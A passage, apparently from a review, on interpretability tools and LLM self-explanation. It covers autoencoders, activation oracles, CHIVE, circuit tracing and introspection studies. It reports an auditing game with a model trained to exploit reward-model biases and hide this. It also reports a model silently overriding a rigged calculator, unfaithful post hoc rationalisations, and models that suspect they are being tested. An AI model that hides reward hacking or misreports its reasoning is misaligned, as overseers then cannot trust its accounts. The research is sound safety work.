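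Li and colleagues' forecasting method would be hard to apply to a large model. They already knew two rules that their models might learn, and could check the forecasts against hundreds of models. Nobody trains hundreds of copies of a leading language model, and the rules it might learn are mostly unknown. The heads were also less informative about the rule nobody expected. No one-layer model had a qualifying head, so the absence of one suggested that a model would not follow the nesting rule, but not whether it would count or go by the first symbol. Li and colleagues also expect random variation and individual heads to matter less, but still matter, in larger models.

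More varied training may narrow the range of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one task to four, then levelled off above one. Larger models can also have more than one explanation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly searched each of five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, for the circuit, or set of connections, that copies a word from earlier in a text. They found different circuits for common and rare words, and even when they repeated the search with the same kind of word. Yet the circuits were largely interchangeable, and in the four larger models a shared core achieved at least 99% of their performance. Two explanations that look different may therefore describe the same computation, in which case choosing between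 them would not affect the forecast.

Huang and colleagues' results come from a model people actually used, but their method needs an account of how the model solves the task. They had only a partial account for the exam questions, which covered subjects from algebra to international law. On familiar versions of those questions, the simulation did slightly worse than the model's own confidence.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a competition that extends the bracket experiment's question to models that solve olympiad mathematics problems. Entrants would use a model's behaviour and internal activity to predict whether it will also solve altered versions of a problem it has solved, such as a geometry problem with different side lengths. In early trials on a model with 8 billion weights, a method based on the model's uncertainty was right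 69% of the time and a probe 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's margin of error was 7.5 percentage points, so it may have been barely better than guessing.

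## Do tools that read a model's internal activity explain why it acted?

Each probe in these experiments tested for one thing that a researcher had chosen in advance, such as whether the model's answer was right. Someone investigating a strange action often doesn't know what to test for. Researchers have therefore built tools that turn a language model's activations into labels or sentences, which an investigator can search for a reason for the action.

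A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces a long list of activations for every token. The tools differ in how they make these lists readable.

### Three ways to make activations readable

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates the activations at one token as a sum of reusable parts called features:

*h* ≈ *b* + *s₁d₁* + *s₂d₂* + …

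Here *h* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant list, each *d* is a fixed list that represents one feature, and each *s* is the strength of that feature at this token. Training brings the sum as close as possible to *h* while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. A person or another language model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and labels the feature. The user sees the labels of the strongest features.

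Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature strengths, and that many features concern only syntax or wording. The researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before an autoencoder extracted features from them. In one test, a model had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version's strongest feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which identifies the mistake but doesn't explain why the model made it.

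An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary language, and answers in words. *LatentQA* describes an early version. To train an oracle, researchers need activations whose content they already know. For example, they can instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, take activations from the conversation that follows, and write questions whose answers are in the instruction.

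The question can also act as a hint, so the oracle may give a likely answer without using the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of the question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. Their paper is mainly about a tool that needs no question.

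A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first takes in the activations at one token and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The second sees only this description and tries to recreate the original activations. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction accurate, which the researchers measure as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

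A score of 0 means an autoencoder does no better than always guessing the average activations, and 1 is perfect. The tested autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one token | Labelled features and their strengths |
| Activation oracle | Activations from a stretch of text, plus a question | An answer in words |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Activations at one token | A free description in words |

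This training does not directly reward true descriptions. One description, for a prompt about a carrot, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But they could measure this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, so there is no similar measure of how often claims about the model's reasoning are right.

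The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Finding a motive that researchers implanted

The best evidence for these tools comes from auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or habit and investigators try to discover it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a 2025 game in which the team with only ordinary access to the model failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, searching the training data and examining sparse-autoencoder features worked best.

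Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an AI auditor had to find the common cause of these habits.

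Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural-language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits and then found a description that linked the habit to known reward-model biases, which comes close to giving a reason. Most attempts still failed, and the tool didn't significantly increase the number of habits that auditors found. Auditors who could search the invented documents did well without it.

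The tool has also helped researchers investigate unintended behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Russian appeared in the tool's descriptions well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

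Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, question how much the tool added in such cases. They told two older Claude models about the language switching, without giving them the activations or the cause, and asked for five guesses. Claude Opus 4.1's first guess matched the published cause in nine tries out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5 named the cause within three guesses in six tries out of ten. Across all four published cases they examined, both models named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. If a language model can usually guess the cause from the behaviour alone, the harder task is to tell which guess is right.

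### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

To test whether the tools help with that task, Karvonen and colleagues needed many naturally occurring behaviours with evidence about their causes. They built an automated system called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The system runs the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
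2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator tests possible causes in 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. **Verify.** A language model acting as a judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

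An investigation costs roughly one to two dollars in fees for the investigator model.

One investigation concerned a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", without changing what the function did, the error occurred in only 1 of 30.

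| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the inputs "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each input does | 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |

The investigator concluded that names suggesting an upper and a lower limit had misled the model. The experiments support this well, but the rest of the investigator's report is less convincing. It rejected the idea that the model was avoiding criticism of the user's code, even though asking the model to find bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

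They turned those effects into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To allow for random variation, they labelled a claim true only if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and false only if it had changed it by at most 15. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b" shifted the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. Removing the rest of the script shifted it by about 6, so its claim would be false. Asking for bugs shifted it by about 44, so its claim would get neither label.

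False claims were hard to dismiss because each came from a hypothesis the investigator had thought worth testing. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims that had a vague cause, had a result they couldn't reproduce, or came from an edit that changed several things at once. For Gemma, removing these and balancing the true and false claims left 1,294 of the original 4,433.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

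The test works like a simulatability test, except that the predictor gets a tool's output instead of an explanation. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also query one of the three tools up to five times. As with the bracket forecasts, the score is the chance that the predictor rates a true claim as more likely than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

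No tool beat reading the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma with two other predictors and got the same result:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

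The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. They still didn't help when the researchers allowed more queries, returned descriptions of more tokens, or had another AI model spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. Putting back the claims the researchers had removed didn't change the result.

The predictor did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma explained a fragment of code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations". The fragment was actually a by-product of decompiling, which turns a finished program back into source code. From the transcript alone, the predictor attributed the mistake to the surrounding decompiled code. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned only compiler optimisation, not decompiling, which suggested that Gemma had memorised an association between the fragment and compiler optimisation. The predictor therefore dropped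 its first explanation and correctly predicted that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the fragment on its own.

In another case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function. Changing that default stopped Gemma from looking up xqc, so it had copied the name from there. But the descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor attributed the choice to the channel's fame and predicted that the edit would make no difference.

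Gains and losses like these roughly cancelled out. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor more often expected an edit to have no effect. Its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%.

The outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Karvonen and colleagues looked for explicit causal statements in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, and found one for only three claims (0.6%). The figure rose to 1.2% when they examined descriptions of every token instead of only those the predictor had chosen.

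Weaker clues were more common. At least one description supported the proposed link for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding this information to the predictor's transcript-based estimate improved its score by only 0.001. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions seem mostly to have repeated what the predictor could already read in the transcript.

A model's written reasoning can leave out the cause too. Karvonen and colleagues also ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought switched on. On one prompt, the model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. With chain of thought on, the transcript-only score was higher, at 0.87, but the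 tools still didn't improve it.

### Why the tools may have failed here

Karvonen and colleagues think implanted behaviours are easier to detect because they leave something out of place in the activations. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for concepts that are active but appear nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, so activations representing the names "max" and "min" would be expected whether or not those names caused the error.

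The researchers suggest three possible reasons why the causal link was missing from the outputs. Activations may not contain enough information to establish it, in which case researchers would need to examine the network's weights or trace its circuits. The link may instead be present in the activations, but current tools can't extract it. Training them on CHIVE's data might help. The predictor may also need a better way of using the tools, although the researchers tried to provide one and failed. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

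The test also left out one of the main uses of such tools. In practice, investigators can edit the prompt or change the activations, but Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor do either, because that would have amounted to running the experiment whose result it had to predict.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for instance, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". A description of the model's activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the second half of the autoencoder to convert both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The activations identified by the tool therefore influenced the rhyme, but they don't fully explain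 it, because the change failed in the other half of the attempts.

A more basic limitation of the test is that anyone who can run the target model can make the edit and see what happens without a tool. The tools would be most useful where no clean edit exists, such as when investigators want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic reports that descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. This is evidence that the suspicion was present, but the model might have behaved the same way without it. Karvonen and colleagues regard a tool's failure on cases researchers can check as a bad sign for cases they can't.

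### Training models to predict the effects of edits

In a second experiment, Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's results to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They showed each model one of its own transcripts and a claim about how an edit would affect its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no. Claude Opus 4.6 had investigated the smaller model, but the larger one had investigated itself, so the larger model's improvement couldn't have come from copying a stronger investigator.

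On investigations not used in training, both models improved substantially and scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training. The same was true on simulated conversations from an automated auditing program, although the training data came mainly from real users.

The training also helped on planted-hint tests, which it had not included. In one test, a user described a dispute and gave an opinion on who was at fault, and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 9% of cases where it hadn't. The larger model ranked the cases better after training, but it still rarely answered yes, even when the opinion had changed the verdict (11% of those cases).

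Training the models to explain their behaviour gave mixed results. The researchers trained them on example reports from the investigators, then asked why they had given their answers in the hint tests. The larger model's accuracy in judging whether the hint was responsible rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve. On CHIVE's own cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but made strong observers less accurate. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, and the strong observers could already predict well from the transcript.

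Without this training, the models' explanations didn't help observers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Mayne and colleagues may have got better results because they mostly studied classifications of structured data, while CHIVE selects unusual behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations.

A model that predicts itself well might be using information about its internal state that other models lack. Researchers call this privileged access. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, and then did the same with data about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target itself did. The training had therefore taught the models facts about behaviour that any similar model could learn.

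Earlier research using the same two models did find privileged access in planted-hint tests. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the effect is fragile or whether a model needs more data to show it across such varied behaviour.

### Tracing circuits inside the network

If a list of active concepts doesn't show which one caused the behaviour, researchers can try to follow the computation from one part of the network to the next. In circuit tracing, they build an attribution graph for one response. Its points are features from a sparse autoencoder, and its lines are gradient-based estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another or the output.

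Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to check an explanation of a misreported calculation. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and later relied on that answer instead of the calculator's. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive anyone.

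In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question. This feature influenced the answer, and a feature for the calculator's 92 also did, but less strongly. The graph therefore gave an estimate of which earlier information had produced the behaviour, which the descriptions in Karvonen and colleagues' test almost never gave.

If the model relied on its own answer because it had one, it should be more likely to accept the calculator's result when the sum is too hard to work out while reading. A graph of one response can't confirm this prediction. Someone would have to test the model on harder sums, where a different part of the network might determine what it does.

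Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their autoencoder to generate hypotheses and checking them with other methods, which may take more resources. Anthropic describes both sparse-autoencoder results and attribution graphs as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret carefully. An attribution graph also can't show the true cause if none of the autoencoder's features represents it.

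Some of this work may become easier. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour, which could help researchers decide where to look. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that researchers may not need sparse autoencoders, because most of a network's individual neurons are understandable. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after later improvements in design.

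Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this view for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that the models' neurons are predictable and easy to describe concisely. Working with neurons would avoid errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces, but researchers would still have to trace how the neurons affect one another in each case.

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks in this way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking it into parts and working out how they interact.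 It now prioritises work that could improve safety within 18 months.

Investigators have a growing need for tools that read a model's internal activity, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning about them in its chain of thought, so investigators can learn less by reading what it writes. More incidents also need explaining, including the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, and explaining them often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation influenced its decisions. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

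## Can a language model explain and predict itself?

Researchers use the term "self-explanation" for a model's own account of why it gave an answer or what would have changed it. The model can write this account as a chain of thought before it answers or as a justification afterwards. Self-explanation is the easiest proposed way to get comprehension-level and projection-level explanations, because asking for one takes a single message, while reading a model's activations takes specialists and a lot of computation.

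A language model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A chain of thought can therefore change the answer that follows it. But the answer also depends on the prompt, so an opinion the user states there can sway the answer even if the reasoning never mentions it. The model may also lean towards an answer from the start and write reasoning that leads to it. Hase and Potts (2026) describe this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* as post hoc rationalisation, in which the reasoning interprets the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seems predetermined.

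A justification written afterwards can't have influenced the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model writes the justification as it writes any other text, without access to the process that produced the answer. This may be too strong, because attention heads carry information forward from earlier positions, including some of what the network computed while answering. But the model need not report that information. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that common training methods never reward a model for correctly predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

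### How often self-explanations help or mislead

The best evidence that self-explanations are useful comes from Mayne and colleagues (2026), who tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of original and changed questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Explanations raised the accuracy of five observer models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gains were 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors.

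Some explanations misled observers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

One of GPT-5.2's misleading explanations concerned a self-driving car. The car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, the same principle required the car to stay on course and kill the women, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

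The victims' sex seems to have mattered more than the principle, and an observer could not have learned this from the explanation. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal like this could be due to chance, as could some of the other highly misleading cases. Chance is less likely here because models from two companies reversed on the same question.

This case looks like concealed bias, but most of the misleading explanations did not. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled observers more often if the two people differed in education or occupation. Differences in race, sex or age had little effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the factors most relevant to the task.

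Larger models aren't reliably better at this. Gains rose steadily with size among the six Qwen 3 models, but the researchers found no clear trend among the proprietary models. More reasoning before the answer helped little.

### People gain less than model observers

In most of these tests, the observer is another language model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) also used 28 people as observers. They saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation.

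Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently help people, but accuracy improved for only five of the seven kinds of follow-up question, stayed the same for one and fell slightly for the other. The sample is too small to establish a two-point gain in accuracy, but the larger rise in confidence suggests that such explanations might make people overconfident.

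According to the participants' notes, an explanation helped when it contained a rule that also applied to the follow-up. One participant used an explanation that mentioned a programme of free or cheaper school lunches to predict GPT-4's answer on whether few students are guaranteed lunch at school. Explanations didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant assumed GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous.

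Model observers gained far more in the same study, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, averaged over explanations from three models. Part of this gain may be an artefact. On one kind of question, the weaker model started at 40.5%, worse than guessing, probably because it could decline to predict. An explanation could raise its score just by making it more willing to answer. The model observers' predictions also matched the people's only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the further concern that a model observer can bypass the explanation altogether.

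Hong and Roth's two studies disagree about which form of self-explanation is more useful:

| Study | Observer | Gain from chain of thought | Gain from later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, general yes-or-no questions | Weaker model | 30 points | 32 points |
| January 2026, general yes-or-no questions | Stronger model | 15 points | 16 points |
| June 2026, questions about a passage | GPT-5-mini | 18 to 24 points | 3 to 4 points |

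In June, Hong and Roth drew both questions in each pair from the same passage, and some questions could not be answered from it. A chain of thought could therefore help the observer predict the model's answer to the second question by repeating facts from the passage or showing how the model handled missing facts. In one case, the chain of thought included the fact that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the observer correctly predicted that the model would not give a founding date for it.

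In the same test, the sentence-based attributions produced gains of 10 to 17 points, less than the chain of thought but several times more than the model's own explanation after the answer. So for these three models, each with seven or eight billion weights, measuring which sentence mattered worked better than asking the model to explain its answer afterwards.

Hong and Roth also trained smaller models to imitate the three models' answers. Step-by-step reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved the imitation, which suggests that the reasoning contains information about a model's behaviour that another model can learn.

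### Asking a model what would change its answer

A doctor whose AI assistant classes a patient as high-risk may ask what would have made the patient low-risk. The assistant might reply that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would have been enough. This answer requires reasoning backward, from a result to an input that would produce it. The doctor can check it by starting a new conversation and giving the assistant the same patient record with the blood pressure changed to 110.

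Mayne and colleagues ran this check in 2025 on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. They used three small datasets on income, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset had two to four features and included every combination of their allowed values, with fewer than 2,000 cases per dataset. They ran each model on every case, so they knew which changes would reverse its answer and which of those was the smallest.

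When asked simply for a change that would reverse their answer, the models usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. All of o3's changes worked, but on house prices they overshot the smallest change that would have worked by an average of 42% of the dataset's full span. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 named the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. A house that large would raise any sensible model's estimate, so the answer reveals almost nothing about how o3 judges houses.

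When asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer, the models usually made one that was too small to do so. On the income data, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, the models found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. A doctor who relied on a change that was too small would wrongly expect the model's answer to change.

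Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler causes of the failure. The answers were stable enough: 91.4% of Llama 3.3's failed changes on the income data still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The best models could also measure distance. When asked to pick the nearest of four cases, o3 was always right. But DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer in the 30 chains of thought examined. It often referred instead to the decision boundary of some external model that it couldn't examine. Telling it to predict its own answer step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

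Later work is more encouraging about the effect of model size. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama and Qwen models judge whether film reviews were positive or negative and whether one sentence followed from another. They asked the models to edit each text as little as possible so that their own answer would change. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the percentage of edits that changed the answer.

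The two studies are compatible. Nobody can list every possible film review, so Kalyvas and colleagues could measure whether an edit changed the model's answer and how much text it preserved, but not whether a smaller edit would also have changed the answer. Changing "terrible" to "great" will reverse most models' verdict on a review, and a model can suggest that edit by understanding reviews, without understanding itself. The researchers also found that asking a model to identify the key evidence first made its edits smaller and closer to what people had marked as important, but less likely to change its answer, so the explanations looked better to people but were less informative about the model.

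### Training for better self-explanations

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-explanation, developers can add a reward for it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores an explanation by how well an outside observer can use it to predict the model's behaviour. In its example, a model explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That is a poor rule, but if the explanation is accurate, a supervisor can tell which requests the model will wrongly refuse or wrongly answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, 2026) rewards models for disclosing that an inserted word or a user's opinion influenced their answer, and reports that they learn to do so.

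Hase and Potts trained models on their chains of thought. With planted hints, the method works like this:

1. The model answers a question that includes a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and then the same question without it.
2. An observer model reads the first question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the second.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to be open about the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the observer predict correctly.
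4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

The method does not teach the model to ignore hints, only to be open about following them. To score it, Hase and Potts combined two rates, so that a model could not do well by blaming the hint every time:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

An observer that detects half of the influenced answers and correctly clears 98% of the others would score 70%. Training raised this score by 35 points in the main result and by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. Before training, the reasoning revealed so little that the observer detected only 12% of influenced answers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Training raised that share to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

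In one example, a woman ate the doughnut her husband was saving for breakfast, and the user did not think this was morally unacceptable. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed, reasoning that the offence was minor. After training, it reasoned that it would normally judge the act unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion. When the user's opinion was left out, it did judge the act unacceptable.

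Hase and Potts also trained models on more general follow-up questions, such as the same question about a different substance or with "most" changed to "least". This raised the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model answering more consistently, not from better reasoning. On the other two, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. A fifth dataset, of general exam questions, showed no improvement.

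The difference probably reflects how much the explanation has to convey. With a planted hint, one sentence admitting its influence is enough to predict the answer without it. But an honest explanation of one answer may not help predict the answer to a related question, which may depend on facts and judgements that never came up the first time. Hase and Potts trained separate models for hints and general questions, and found that training on one didn't help with the other.

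The trained models became more open about hints they had never seen in training, but mainly when the hint favoured an answer. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, and only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. So a supervisor can't assume that a model trained to admit one kind of influence will admit others.

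Prompting helped less than training. Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked made its reasoning more informative, but the trained version scored 25 points higher than the untrained version did with the best prompt. For gpt-oss-120b, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) suggests that developers could instead train a model's behaviour to match its explanations. GPT-5.2's stated principle would then become true because the model had learned to follow it. This could make a system more predictable without anyone finding out why it used to behave differently.

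### Do models know things about themselves that outsiders don't?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats privileged access, a model's use of internal information that outsiders lack, as a hypothesis with evidence for and against it. If models have this access, they can explain themselves in ways no outside forecaster can match. Otherwise, a supervisor might learn as much by asking a different model, which would have less reason to protect the first.

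In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues introduced the usual test, which compares a model trained to predict itself with a second model trained on the same data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model was better than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour in hypothetical situations.

Li and colleagues found a larger difference. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a planted hint. In another task, the two models predicted the effect of replacing some of Qwen's activations with those from a different prompt. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer would change and what it would become.

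| What the model had to predict about Qwen | Trained Qwen | Trained Llama | Untrained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Effect of replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the hint mattered in about half of them. So if a model has privileged access, it may still need training to use it.

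A third task suggests another reading of these results. Li and colleagues gave models features from inside Llama-3.1-8B and trained the models to describe what each feature responded to. Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen, but the closely related Llama-3-8B did just as well. Performance depended on how similar a model's activations were to those of Llama-3.1-8B. Another model that is similar enough may therefore have the same advantage, in which case the knowledge isn't private to one model.

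Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations beat substitutes by 2 to 4 points, but similarity could also account for this advantage, because all the substitutes came from other model families. They did rule out the possibility that the advantage arises only because models that reason before answering repeat that reasoning in their explanations. The Gemma 3 models don't reason first, and their own explanations still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

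Two other groups found no advantage. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of edits to ordinary conversations, and Song and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgements about whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that the apparent advantage of a model's own judgements came largely from similarity between models.

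Song and colleagues also examined reports about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature equally well.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as self-knowledge. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models trained on examples of insecure code can state "The code I write is insecure", although nobody trained them to describe their code. Such a model has learned something about its habits, which could help a user predict what it will do. But to explain why it wrote a particular line of code, it would need information about that occasion, which it may not have. *Emergent Introspective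 Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, but not that this shows awareness of their own processing.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives two conditions for introspection in this stronger sense. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and the model must represent those states as its own, not merely react to them.

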